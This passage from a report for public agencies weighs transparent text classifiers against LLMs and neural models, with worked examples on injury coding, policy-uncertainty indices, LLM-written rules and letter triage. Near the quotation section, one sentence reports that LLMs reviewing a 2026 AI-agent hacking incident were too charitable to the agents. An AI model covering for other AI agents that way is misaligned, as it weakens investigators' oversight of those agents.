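| Event | 52.4 | 61.3 | 69.8 | 8.5 |
| Source | 62.8 | 66.7 | 75.8 | 9.1 |

The transparent model, logistic regression, was more accurate than the staff on every code, and the neural network was more accurate than both. On average, the network made 24% fewer errors than logistic regression. If a model coded all 300,000 descriptions, choosing logistic regression over the network would add about 10,000 wrong codes a year for the part of the body and about 25,000 for the event.

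The nurse's report suggests why the gap varies so much. "Strained" and "lower back" nearly match the codes for the nature of the injury and the part of the body. The event is harder to code. It is "overexertion in catching", but "slipped" points towards a fall, and only the order of the words shows that the patient slipped. The source of an injury is probably hard to code for a different reason. Almost anything can injure a worker, so many of the relevant words are rare, and a linear classifier has to learn each one separately. Measure found that the network had placed "nurse", "nursing" and "RN" close together, which lets it apply what it learns about one word to the others.

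Broader categories narrow the gap. When Measure counted only the first two digits of each code, the gap fell from 8.5 points to 5.3 for the event and from 3.6 to 2.0 for the occupation. An agency that needs only broad categories gives up less accuracy by using a transparent model.

For every possible code, the logistic regression has a weight for each word and word pair in its training data, so it is "readable" only in the sense that an analyst could recompute one result at a time. No model could avoid all of the remaining errors, because pairs of experts gave the same code only 70.4% of the time, and a job title such as "firefighter/paramedic" fits two codes equally well.

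The bureau switched to neural networks in 2018, according to Oh. The computer assigns a code only when the code's estimated probability passes a threshold, and people assign the rest. The computer's share rose between 2017 and 2018 from 70% to 94% for the nature of the injury and from 46% to 59% for the event, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025). Part of the rise may come from a lower threshold, but a few points of accuracy can evidently save a lot of staff time. Oh lists drawbacks that include possible biases from the internet text used to train the current network, and the fact that the bureau can't yet share the network with outsiders.

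Rudin's rule would have allowed the switch from logistic regression to the network, since the network was more accurate on every code. Jin and Mihalcea's preference for transparent models that "can do the work well" might have ruled it out, because the logistic regression already did the work better than the staff.

### Articles about policy uncertainty

The gap is much larger when the transparent model is a short word list that somebody wrote by hand. Economists track uncertainty about economic policy by counting newspaper articles that contain at least one term from each of three groups: "economic" and "economy"; "uncertain" and "uncertainty"; and policy terms such as "Congress", "deficit" and "White House". The economists who devised this rule also had people read and label about 12,000 articles. *Narratives to Numbers* (Hartley, 2025) used 10,393 of those labels to compare the rule with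 trained models.

One of these was a support vector machine (SVM), which learns from word counts where to draw the boundary between two categories. An SVM with a straight boundary is a linear classifier and just as readable, but Hartley also tried curved boundaries, which are less readable, when searching for the best version. The others were language models that Hartley fine-tuned (trained further) on the labelled articles.

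The keyword rule found 45% of the articles that human readers had marked as relevant, and the best language model found 82%. F1 rose from about 0.53 to 0.77. A language model that saw only the headlines did as well as the keyword rule with the full articles. Even among articles that readers had felt certain about, the rule misclassified 38%, against 18% for one of the best language models. When readers were unsure, the error rates were much closer, at 42% and 37%.

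The SVM scored in between, with an F1 of roughly 0.68. So more than half of the improvement over the keyword rule came from learning weights from labelled examples, which a transparent model can also do. An agency that compares only its old word list with a new LLM will attribute the accuracy gap to transparency, when most of it comes from the word list.

Hartley also had the models sort articles by area of policy. The language model gives each article a probability, so its results depend on the threshold for a "yes". The table shows F1 at two thresholds, one that balances finding relevant articles against leaving out irrelevant ones and one that maximizes F1.

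| Area of policy | Keyword rule | SVM | Language model, balanced threshold | Language model, threshold chosen for F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Trade | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Monetary policy | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Government spending | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

With the higher scores, the language model leads the SVM in F1 by 0.13 on trade and 0.20 on monetary policy. With the balanced threshold, the leads shrink to 0.04 and about 0.05. The SVM gave only yes-or-no answers, and Hartley did not tune a threshold for it. Rudin warns about this kind of uneven tuning, and a fairer comparison would probably show a gap somewhere in between. The 0.20 lead on monetary policy corresponds to less than two percentage points of plain accuracy, because few articles are about monetary policy.

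The keyword scores may be too low simply because the program matched parts of longer words. For financial regulation, a smaller category, the keyword rule was wrong about 68% of articles. Its list includes "sec", "occ" and "ots", the abbreviations of three US regulators, which the program may have found inside "second", "occur" and "lots". Similarly, it may have matched "the fed", a keyword for monetary policy, in "the federal government". If so, a programmer could fix much of the problem in minutes.

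Keyword rules also miss misspelled words, and this weakness is harder to fix. Hartley ran one of the fine-tuned models on about 360 million scanned newspaper articles from 1800 to 1964, which are full of transcription errors. The model flagged between 1% and 3% of them, while the keywords matched 0.003%. Nobody has labelled these articles, so some of the extra flags may be false alarms, and the policy terms include the Federal Reserve, which did not exist before 1913. Still, a rule that needs an exact match will miss "uncertalnty", and an agency that scans its paper post should expect similar losses.

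Better labels also changed what the index measured. For 2006 to 2012, which was held back from training, the keyword index had a correlation of 0.24 with an index built from the human labels, compared with 0.70 for a language model. But when Hartley repeated a well-known analysis of share prices, the published keyword index rose as returns fell, while the new indices showed no such link. The link returned when Hartley kept only articles with a negative tone. The keyword rule had apparently been picking out alarming news, and the language model added much routine coverage that the human readers would also have called policy uncertainty. An agency that replaces a word list with a better model may likewise see a trend change even though the letters have not changed.

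### Where counting words is nearly enough

Several comparisons from 2026 show much smaller gaps. They use logistic regression on word counts with tf.idf weights, which play down common words.

*Baszta* (2026) reports results for two models that sort Polish text into safety categories. Averaged over the categories, logistic regression had an F1 of 0.868 and a fine-tuned neural network 0.911. On text from another source, the scores fell to 0.462 and 0.496. Each model's drop of about 0.41 was roughly ten times the difference between the models. However, these averages give rare categories as much weight as common ones. When every label counts equally, the network leads by 0.14 on the unfamiliar text, so it performs better on the most common categories.

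In *SHELF* (2026), a set of library cataloguing tests, a word-frequency model came first at identifying a text's register and third at assigning it one of 21 subjects. On the subject test, it scored higher than three of the four largest neural models.

In *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), logistic regression was more accurate than a fine-tuned network, with 89.9% of answers right across six tasks against 84.2%. But each logistic regression had trained on examples of its own task, including 443 for a human resources task for which the network had no training examples. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the value of labelled examples than for the accuracy of transparent models.

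The neural models in *Baszta* and *Sirius-Tiamat* are small by current standards, and a leading LLM might do better, but the results fit the injury data. The accuracy gap tends to be small when the categories are broad, each has its own vocabulary, and there are plenty of labelled examples, as when deciding whether a letter belongs with the housing team or the parks team. The gap tends to be large when the answer depends on who did what to whom, when people can express the same idea in many ways, or when the transparent model is only a word list. Finding letters from people at risk has all three problems if the office relies on a word list. Training a linear classifier on labelled letters would remove the last problem, but the classifier would still struggle with sentences like "I don't see the point of carrying on".

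Among opaque models, a smaller one can be more accurate than a larger one. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compares two LLMs, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with fine-tuned encoders, which are smaller networks that turn a text into numbers for a classifier. The LLMs were given only an instruction and sometimes a few examples. The best LLM scored higher than the best encoder on film reviews, with an F1 of 96.5% against 94.8%, and tied with it on short statements of opinion. The best encoder scored higher at sorting news by topic, with 94.6% against 91.4%, and slightly higher at sorting encyclopedia entries. Classifying a million texts cost between $5 and $33 with the encoders and between $192 and $2,702 with the LLMs.

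Both LLMs are now well behind the best, so a newer one might reverse some of these results. The encoders were also trained on 25,000 to 560,000 labelled texts, more than most agencies have. But for an agency with thousands of labelled documents, an LLM with an instruction may not be the most accurate option. Valdes Gonzalez did not test a transparent model, so the study doesn't show how close a linear classifier would have come.

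### Finding themes

Newer topic models have not always been better. Neural topic models use a neural network to find topics, and their developers had promoted them with automatic quality scores. In *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2022) instead tested whether a model finds similar topics each time it runs and whether its topics match categories people had assigned. The neural models did worse than an established classical method on both tests. One collection used in this line of work contains bills from the US Congress, which people had sorted under 21 broad and 114 narrow labels, according to *TopicGPT* (2023). On this evidence, an agency lost nothing by using the older method. Hoyle and colleagues also found that combining several models reliably beat the individual ones, which is another reason to run a topic model many times.

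LLMs may have changed how much accuracy a transparent model gives up, but the available figures are hard to interpret. The UK's Department for Transport tried LDA and three other ways of grouping text while building a tool to analyse consultation responses (*AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation*, 2025). LDA had an F1 of 0.67 for finding the right themes, and k-means clustering, the best of the other three, had 0.77. K-means starts with a guess at the centre of each group, then repeatedly assigns every item to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the middle of its group until the groups stop changing.

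Every method relied on an LLM to break the responses into separate points beforehand and to name the themes afterwards, so this did not compare a transparent method with an opaque one. LDA grouped the points by their words, while the other methods used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network uses to represent the meaning of a text.

Nearly all of LDA's deficit was in recall. It missed 38% of the themes, against 19% for k-means, while its precision was slightly higher, at 0.81 against 0.77. Splitting the responses into single points may have hurt LDA, because it learns from words that appear together and a single point contains few of them. Embeddings alone can't explain why k-means led, because the other two methods also used them and scored only 0.67 and 0.68. K-means also had help from an LLM, which chose the number of groups and their starting centres.

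The department eventually chose LLMs for every step, mainly because the LLMs found themes more consistently and left more room for improvement. The 0.67 is not the score of a transparent method, because an analyst could have recomputed only the grouping step in the middle. The department did not report how LDA performs on the original responses.

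## Can a language model help to build a transparent one?

An LLM can do part of the work while a model that people can read makes the decision. In the Department for Transport's trial of topic models, only the grouping step was readable, but other designs make more of the steps readable. These designs differ mainly in whether the agency still needs the LLM when a new letter arrives.

### Rules that an LLM writes in advance

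Extraction rules take little compute to run and are easy to check, but writing them by hand is slow. *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) uses an LLM to write them as regular expressions, based on a description of the task and some labelled examples. A program runs the rules, groups their mistakes by type and sends a sample to the LLM, which proposes repairs. The program keeps a repair only if it doesn't lower F1, or if it improves precision, on labelled texts set aside for this test. The finished rules then run without the LLM.

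On 200 customer queries to a bank, the rules had a precision of 97.6% and a recall of 61.0%, while the same LLM, asked directly, scored 98.0% on both. A rule that matched was nearly always right, but more than a third of the queries matched no rule. An office could use the rules to sort the texts they match and pass the rest to staff.

Kovács and colleagues also looked for personal information in decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. The rules did better than the LLM on dates, quantities and case numbers, which have a regular format, and worse on names, places and organisations. People could repair a rule by commenting on it. The rule for quantities wrongly matched case numbers such as 1432/03, and one sentence of feedback raised its F1 from 0.06 to 0.36. In the same round, the F1 for demographic details, which nobody had commented on, fell from 0.40 to 0.38. An office that repairs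 rules this way should rerun all its tests after each round of repairs.

Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, ask the LLM for one rule at a time. After each rule, a program gives more weight to the examples that the rules so far get wrong, and draws the next sample for the LLM accordingly. The program also decides how much each rule counts:

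rule weight = ½ × log(p ÷ q)

For an office sorting urgent letters, p would be the share of the total example weight from urgent letters that match the rule, and q the share from other letters that match it. A tiny constant prevents division by zero. If p is 0.20 and q is 0.02, the rule gets a weight of 1.15. A new letter's score is a constant plus the weights of the rules it matches.

With 200 training examples, this method misclassified 8.0% of queries on five types of bank query. RuleChef, using the same small LLM, misclassified at least 34.9% with 100 or more examples. On five collections of reviews and spam, the LLM's word rules had an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 26.0% for an older program that searches for such rules statistically. Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference to the LLM's knowledge of language, but some of it may also come from the LLM having seen these public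 collections in training. On a collection whose labels came out after the LLM's training ended, the difference was only 1.5 percentage points. This is only one task, but it may be a better guide for an agency, because the LLM won't have seen the agency's own letters either.

Some categories of document have no fixed text pattern for a rule to match. In *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026), 48 regular expressions correctly classified 84% of documents containing login credentials, but none of the confidential or medical ones. A fine-tuned LLM correctly classified 96% of the credential documents, 100% of the confidential ones and 68% of the medical ones. The regular expressions targeted strings such as card numbers, which partly explains the zeros, but letters from people at risk have no fixed pattern either.

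In *LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines*, Gao, Yadav and colleagues (2026) try to widen the vocabulary by having the LLM write practice texts. A Tsetlin machine is a classifier made of short clauses, such as "parliament AND election". Each clause that matches a text counts as a vote for or against a category, and the machine picks the category with the most net votes. During training, the program keeps a separate counter for each word that a clause could include. The counter goes up when including the word helps and down when it doesn't, and the program adds the word to the clause once the counter passes the halfway mark.

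GPT-4o first split each category into reasons, such as "positive due to plot", and wrote 200 artificial texts for each. One Tsetlin machine learned typical words from these texts. The program then added those words to matching real texts, and a second Tsetlin machine learned from the expanded texts. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the neural network BERT for comparison.

| Task | Tsetlin machine alone | With the LLM's practice texts | BERT |
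|---|---|---|---|
| News, 4 topics | 88.3 | 93.1 | 94.8 |
| News, 52 topics | 84.6 | 94.5 | 94.3 |
| Long film reviews | 90.6 | 92.1 | 93.5 |
| Short film phrases | 75.6 | 85.2 | 94.0 |

Gao and colleagues did not compare their machine with an LLM prompted directly, and BERT dates from 2018, so we don't know how much less accurate their machine is than a current LLM.

The added words also make the result harder to interpret than it looks. One of the paper's successful examples is the sentence "There was no evidence of immunosuppression". The program adds "immune", "suppression" and "evasion" to the text, which then matches a clause containing the first two words and gets the tag for immune evasion. That tag may agree with the official label, but the clause ignores "no evidence". An analyst could trace the added words back through the first machine, but a claimant shown the matching clause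 would find words in it that they never wrote.

### Questions that an LLM answers about every text

A concept bottleneck model turns each text into values for concepts that people understand, and computes the decision from those values alone. With an LLM, the concepts can simply be questions. Suppose a housing office receives this invented complaint:

"I reported the leak in March and again in May, and nobody has come. My son's asthma is worse, and the ceiling over his bed has started to bulge."

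The office wants to find urgent repairs. It has four yes-or-no questions, with weights fitted by logistic regression to old letters that staff labelled. The constant is −2.2.

| Question | LLM's answer | Weight | Added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the writer describe a present danger? | yes | +1.9 | +1.9 |
| Is someone in the home ill or disabled? | yes | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| Has the writer reported the problem before? | yes | +0.6 | +0.6 |
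| Has someone already fixed the problem? | no | −2.4 | 0 |

The score is −2.2 + 1.9 + 1.1 + 0.6 = 1.4, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 0.80. If the office flags letters with a probability above 0.5, it will flag this one, whereas a word list would flag it only if the list included "bulge".

The office could instead give the LLM the questions and weights and ask it for a verdict, but *RLIE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that this gave mixed results and often lowered accuracy. Logistic regression on the LLM's judgements for each rule was more accurate and more stable. LLMs seem to be better at judging a text against individual rules than at combining those judgements into a verdict.

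An LLM can also write the questions. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ten yes-or-no questions and answer them for every text. After each round, the model received the questions that had helped and the texts that the regression had misclassified, and it replaced the weak questions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

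| Task | Word counts | Features, first attempt | Features, after revision | LLM asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 80.0 | 82.7 | 81.3 | 89.7 |
| Emotion in online comments | 31.3 | 34.7 | 41.0 | 38.7 |
| Credit risk | 62.3 | 65.3 | 69.0 | 50.7 |

On news, the readable decision scored about eight points lower than the direct LLM. On emotions, it did better by about two comments in a hundred, which is less than the direct LLM's own variation between test sets. The credit result is striking but provides little evidence about text, because the data were numbers from credit reports written out as sentences. The LLM called 81% of applicants risky when half were. The revised features were thresholds, such as fewer than 15 satisfactory trades, which a program can check without an LLM. Butler and colleagues did not try a linear model on the original numbers.

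The search in this experiment kept any feature that raised accuracy, without anyone approving it. An agency should add an approval step, which it could do easily. A question such as "Does the letter contain spelling mistakes?" might predict urgency, but no official would defend using it. Asking an LLM directly for features may also not be the best method. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) got better results by having LLMs compare texts in pairs and then combining their reasons statistically.

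### Forty-seven questions about the Iraq War

The same approach can describe a whole collection. In *Leveraging Language Models for Interpretable Analysis of Narratives in a Large Corpus*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied 1,138 speeches to the UN General Assembly from 2002 to 2007. They used a topic model to pick the 200 most relevant to the Iraq War. One LLM wrote 47 multiple-choice questions, and another answered them for each speech. A statistical model then grouped answers that tend to occur together into "narratives", much as a topic model groups words.

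It found one narrative for the war, one against it and one that did not address it. Countries in the US-led coalition mostly fell under the first, which is a reasonable external check on the model. Anyone can also read the likeliest answers behind each narrative, and those behind the pro-war narrative contradict each other. According to one, the speech justifies the war as a way to stop weapons of mass destruction from spreading, but according to another, it gives other reasons "without emphasizing WMD proliferation". The narrative probably mixes speeches from before the invasion with later ones. An LLM's summary of the narrative mentions only the first answer, so a minister who read just the summary would not learn of the contradiction.

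To save money, Bai and colleagues also had the LLM answer the questions for only 100 speeches, then predicted the answers for the rest from their similarity to those 100. The predicted probabilities were fairly reliable on average, which may be good enough for estimating how many consultation responses oppose a plan. They would be a poor basis for a decision about one person's letter, because the prediction would be based on the LLM's answers about similar letters.

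### The opacity moves to the answers

An official can recompute the housing complaint's score of 1.4 from the four answers, but cannot trace how the LLM got those answers from the letter. The method as a whole is therefore not transparent. If the LLM had missed the danger in "started to bulge", the score would have been −0.5, the probability would have been 0.38, and the letter would have waited.

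More questions mean more chances of a wrong answer. If each answer is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, all four answers are right for 81% of letters. With ten questions the figure is 60%, and with 47 it is 9%. Many of those errors would not change the result, but a longer list is also harder for people to inspect. *AnyBottle* (2026) makes the same criticism of concept bottlenecks with large vocabularies.

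The LLM may also respond to something other than what a question asks. Suppose it answers yes to "Does the writer describe a present danger?" whenever a letter is angry, and angry letters in the training set were often urgent. The regression would give the question a large weight and the flags would look accurate, but officials who thought they were prioritising dangerous homes would be prioritising angry tenants. Because accuracy on the final category cannot reveal this, staff have to compare the LLM's answers with the letters one question at a time. Butler and colleagues also call for testing the answers separately.

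There is little evidence on how much an LLM's bad answers reduce a transparent model's accuracy. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a model that identified birds in photographs was right 74.3% of the time when trained on experts' descriptions and 68.5% when trained on ChatGPT's. That test used images rather than text, and its LLM is now old. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that earlier designs did not account for how unsure the LLM was. In the housing example, a yes counts the same however unsure the LLM was.

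Even so, this is better than asking the LLM whether the letter is urgent. A clerk can check in seconds whether a letter mentions an illness, correct a wrong answer and recompute the score. A tenants' group could also dispute the weights, for example by arguing that illness should count for more than 1.1.

An LLM can also write a rule that then runs without it. The rule may be bad, but anyone can read it and see the mistake, and it will give the same result next year. If an LLM answers the questions, a supplier's update can change the answers even if the questions and weights stay the same. Kumar and colleagues cite the investigation of a 2026 hacking incident involving AI agents as a case where this distinction mattered. The investigators used LLMs to write simple patterns for sorting the agents' messages. Elsewhere in the investigation, they had found that LLMs reading the material directly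 could be too charitable to the agents.

### Quotations that a program can check

The office can make the answers easier to check by requiring a quotation with each one. For the question about illness, the LLM would have to return "My son's asthma is worse", and a program would reject the answer if those words were not in the letter. In the strictest version, the LLM returns only the quotation and a person draws the conclusion. This is the kind of well-controlled output that Jin and Mihalcea accept even from a black box.

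Good LLMs now copy text accurately. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had fourteen LLMs answer 222 medical questions from official guidelines, with a word-for-word quotation for every claim. A program checked the quotations against the guidelines, allowing for formatting differences and an ellipsis in the middle. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but an LLM judge found that the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. The best model, GPT-5 mini, had 78.3% of its claims fully supported. In most of the failures, the quotations supported part of the claim. When Zhang and colleagues searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims that were fully supported rose to 85.1%, so it had usually quoted too little rather than made something up.

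Quotations should match the source exactly, apart from details such as spacing. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) accepted quotations that were merely similar to the source, and only 0.6% to 1.4% failed, excluding tables and figures. But on one common measure, "The council did reply" is 91% similar to "The council did not reply", well above the paper's thresholds of 70% to 80%. An ellipsis can also remove a "not", so an office would do better to forbid ellipses.

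Quotations mainly help to check "yes" answers, because there is usually nothing to quote for a "no". If the LLM overlooks the bulging ceiling, it returns no quotation for the program to check, so misses are as hard to find as they are with a word list.

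## When should an agency choose the transparent model?

If a transparent model does the job as well as an opaque one, then under Rudin's rule the agency should use it. Transparent models are often less accurate on text, so the agency has to decide what it would gain by accepting more mistakes. The four main possible benefits are that people can contest the grounds for a decision, staff can find and fix faults, an auditor can reproduce a result years later, and sensitive files can stay inside the agency. Only the first two require a model that people can read.

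### What the lost accuracy buys

The need to reproduce past results and the need to keep sensitive files in-house are reasons for an agency to control its model, whether or not the model is transparent. If an auditor asks in 2031 why a letter waited three weeks in 2026, an agency that kept the letter, the word list and the program can run them again and get the same answer. This may be impossible with a rented LLM, because the supplier may have changed or withdrawn it, but an agency can keep and rerun a copy of an open model such as BART. Sensitive files can also stay in the building with an opaque model, as they did when researchers ran an LLM on local machines for the Canadian child welfare agency. In practice, both needs are still reasons to prefer word lists and linear classifiers, because a small council can run those on an ordinary laptop and may have neither the hardware nor the staff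 for a good LLM.

A transparent model makes it easier for people to contest a decision. Suppose an office uses a rule to select benefit claims for fraud investigation, and the rule flags a claimant's letter for the phrase "cash in hand". If the office tells the claimant this, they can explain that the sentence was about a job that ended two years ago, which may settle the matter that day. If an opaque model flagged the letter, the claimant can only insist that they are honest, and the investigation may take months to confirm it.

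Reading a model can also reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. *Explainable machine learning for public policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals routinely gave them more intensive care, and the model had no information about that care. A classifier trained on records of which letter writers later came to harm could make a similar mistake. It might give "social worker" a negative weight because people who mention one already have some help. An official who reads the weights can spot this. A deep network could learn the same pattern, but an official would probably have to suspect it and test for it to find it.

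### The case for the more accurate model

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that patients care more about whether a treatment works than about whether their doctor knows how it works. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) recounts his example of aspirin, which doctors prescribed for nearly a century without understanding how it relieved pain. London concludes that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit makes up for the lost accuracy.

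This argument is strong when the letters come from people at risk, who presumably care more about whether a caseworker opens their letter than about whether the office can explain its sorting. But unlike aspirin, a classifier that passed its tests may fail months later because the supplier has updated it or people have started writing about a new benefit. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* treats opacity in medicine as a problem when it makes a model less likely to work in new settings, or makes clinicians and machines worse at deciding together. The public may also value explanation more outside medicine. Hatherley and colleagues cite a citizens' jury whose members were more likely to put explanation ahead of accuracy in other fields than in health care.

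Their main reply to London is that benefit to patients depends on what staff do with the output as well as on accuracy in tests. If clinicians ignore or misread a black box's output, a less accurate system that they understand could do more good. This is a possibility rather than a finding, but an agency can check it by recording how often its staff dismiss correct flags.

In *Against Interpretability*, Maya Krishnan (2020) objects to the demand for interpretability. According to a summary by Pedeferri (2021), Krishnan argues that the term is too vague to serve as a requirement, and that the cause of an output is not a justification for it. For example, a person doesn't justify an answer by listing which of their neurons fired. Krishnan also regards interpretability as a means to ends such as fairness, which an agency could pursue in other ways. Krishnan does not claim to make a decisive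 case for abandoning interpretability.

The distinction between causes and justifications is useful, but it also counts against some readable models. A weight of −0.7 on "thank" explains why a polite letter scored low, but doesn't justify making the letter wait. With a short rule, the cause and the justification are closer together. For example, "the letter says there is no food in the house" is both what triggered the flag and a sensible reason for it. Pursuing fairness directly is also limited, because an agency can only test for faults it has thought of. Few people would have thought to test whether a list of negative words was counting the "vice" in "vice-president".

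Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, welcome simple models where they are feasible, but consider them difficult to build for text. They argue that people can trust a model without understanding it if it is reliable and there is an acceptable ethical justification for how its benefits and harms are distributed. They compare this to an American appeal court, which checks whether the trial judge made errors and gave sound reasons, without trying to discover the judge's true motives. The comparison works when an official decides a case afresh, since a refusal of housing can be judged on the evidence in the file. It works less well when a model sorts letters, because nobody records the reasons for giving a letter low priority.

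Babic and colleagues also imagine a fully transparent system for allocating donated organs that marks down anyone who drives a red sports car. People would trust this system less once they understood it, so transparency does not guarantee trust. But they would distrust it because they could see the rule about cars, which might go unnoticed for years in an opaque system.

Another argument is that human readers are opaque too. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) reviews evidence of this and warns that people may be holding automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. Young (2022) reports that some psychologists attribute the higher standard to a mistaken belief that we understand how other people decide. Human readers are also inconsistent. The expert coders of injury reports disagreed on about three codes in ten.

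Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* sets out the argument in two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and the second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that AI should be more transparent. The second premise is doubtful, because an agency may have good reason to improve whichever decision-maker it can. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* likewise defends a higher standard for algorithms in some situations. Scale is one reason for a higher standard. A caseworker who takes letters in broken English less seriously affects one caseload, but a model with the same fault affects every letter the agency receives. The comparison with people mainly bears on whether opaque software should replace them. It does little to help an agency choose between an LLM and a word list, since both are software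 and the word list is readable.

### Who needs an explanation, and for what

Amarasinghe and colleagues draw on more than 100 projects with governments and nonprofits to consider who would use an explanation, and they identify five uses. The last column shows how each use applies to an office that sorts letters.

| Who | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Find faults in the model | Notice the negative weight on "social worker" |
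| Senior officials and regulators | Decide whether to adopt the model | Check that the main grounds for a flag make sense |
| Caseworkers | Decide whether to act on a flag | Dismiss a match on "killing time" |
| Caseworkers | Decide what to do | See that the writer has no food and arrange a delivery |
| Affected people | Dispute a decision or get a better one next time | Point out that a phrase was about someone else |

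Amarasinghe and colleagues consider transparent models potentially suitable for all five purposes. But they found no study that tested either transparent models or explanations of opaque ones with real staff doing a real task with real data, in a design that isolates the effect of the explanation. The benefits of a transparent model are therefore plausible but largely unmeasured, whereas an agency can count the extra mistakes the model makes.

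### Two thousand people at risk

Suppose an office receives 100,000 letters a year, 2,000 of them from people at risk. Its rules flag 4,000 letters and find 1,400 of these people. An opaque model flags 3,000 letters and finds 1,800. The rules are 96.8% accurate and the opaque model is 98.6% accurate. Choosing the rules because staff can read them would lower accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points, but the office would miss 400 more people at risk each year.

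The choice harms those people, while much of the benefit goes to the office, which can explain its sorting to an auditor. The people whom the rules miss are likely to be those who describe their situation indirectly, misspell words or write in a second language. They could in principle contest the word list, but most will never learn that a program sorted their letter, and some will be in no state to complain. People flagged for early reading have no need to contest the flag. Given these numbers, the office should not rely on the rules alone. A fraud flag is different because it harms the person flagged, who can use the stated reason to contest it.

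Using both methods would help, but how much depends on how many of the same people they find. That overlap must be at least 1,200 (1,400 + 1,800 − 2,000) and can be at most 1,400. Suppose they share 1,300, along with 400 false alarms.

| Flag a letter if | Letters flagged | People found | People missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the rules match | 4,000 | 1,400 | 600 | 2,600 |
| the model flags it | 3,000 | 1,800 | 200 | 1,200 |
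| either does | 5,300 | 1,900 | 100 | 3,400 |
| both do | 1,700 | 1,300 | 700 | 400 |

Adding the rules to the model reduces the number of people missed from 200 to 100. To find the additional 100 people, staff have to read 2,300 more letters. At five minutes each, that is less than two hours of reading per person found, which seems well worth it. Letters flagged by both methods are good ones to read first, but flagging only those letters would be a bad choice. The letters of the 500 people whom only the model found are useful for improving the rules, because they contain phrases that the list lacks.

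A real office would not know that there were 2,000 people to find. Once staff had read all the flagged letters, though, they could estimate the total from the overlap:

estimated total = found by the rules × found by the model ÷ found by both

This gives 1,400 × 1,800 ÷ 1,300, or about 1,938 people, which implies that both methods missed the same 38 people. They actually missed 100. The formula assumes that the two methods miss people independently, but a letter that is hard for the rules is often hard for the model too, so the office should treat the estimate as a minimum.

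The gap between the methods also depends on how many flagged letters staff have time to check. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that agencies can often act on only a fixed number of cases, and that tests should reflect this limit. One mental health programme, for example, could reach only 200 people at a time. If caseworkers can check only 3,000 letters, and they work through those flagged by the rules in no particular order, they will find about 1,050 people at risk. The model's lead then grows from 400 people to 750.

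If caseworkers distrust the model, that lead could disappear, as Hatherley and colleagues would warn. Assuming caseworkers have time for every flag and act on all the rules' correct ones, the rules will help more people than the model if caseworkers dismiss over 22% of the model's correct flags. But caseworkers might equally lose patience with the rules, because 65% of the rules' flags are false alarms, compared with 40% of the model's.

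### When there is no right answer to count

The letters office can count the people it misses, but analysts who look for themes often cannot measure what they miss. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes a study in which Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle of Cambridge University analysed 63 United Nations documents about AI in four ways, three of which used software. A "code" is a label for a meaningful passage, and analysts group codes into themes.

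| Method | Result | Evidence from the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Five experts reading by hand | The standard for depth, including relationships and assumptions that the texts leave unstated | Their own close reading |
| Topic model | 14 rough topics | No quotations |
| Custom version of GPT-4 following a written protocol | 713 codes, which the researchers built into 12 themes | A quotation for every code |
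| Script that sent each document to a GPT model | 473 codes and 57 overlapping themes, later reduced to 9 | Quotations with the codes |

Turobov and Coyle found no technical criterion for choosing among the methods. All four covered the same core areas, such as human rights and security, but they differed in speed, depth and control over interpretation. The number of codes does not show which method is best, since 713 codes may only divide the material more finely than 473. Even the automated script needed people to write the criteria for merging 57 themes into 9. Whoever writes those criteria decides which themes reach a minister, and a better LLM would not change that. Turobov and Coyle therefore want the accountable officer in each department to approve the method. Their conclusion does not extend to the letters office, which can use the number of people missed as a very good technical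 criterion.

The transparent method was also the hardest to check against the documents because, unlike both LLM methods, it gave no quotations, though anyone with the topic model's tables can recompute its figures. Turobov and Coyle recommend that analysts normally let an LLM do the first round of coding and then develop the themes themselves, following a written protocol and recording how they produced the evidence. The LLM's faults included spurious output and uneven compliance with instructions, so its work needed checking throughout. Both LLM methods also sent the documents to a commercial supplier, which hardly matters for UN policy papers but would rule out both methods for a department that is not allowed to share its files.

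### Questions to ask, in order

The early questions can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Could people simply read the documents? At ten minutes each, 500 consultation responses take one person a little over two weeks, and the agency may not need a model at all. At the same pace, 100,000 letters would take nearly ten years.

2. What happens to someone if the output is wrong, and can the agency undo it? If an error only delays a change of address, the agency can choose on cost and accuracy.

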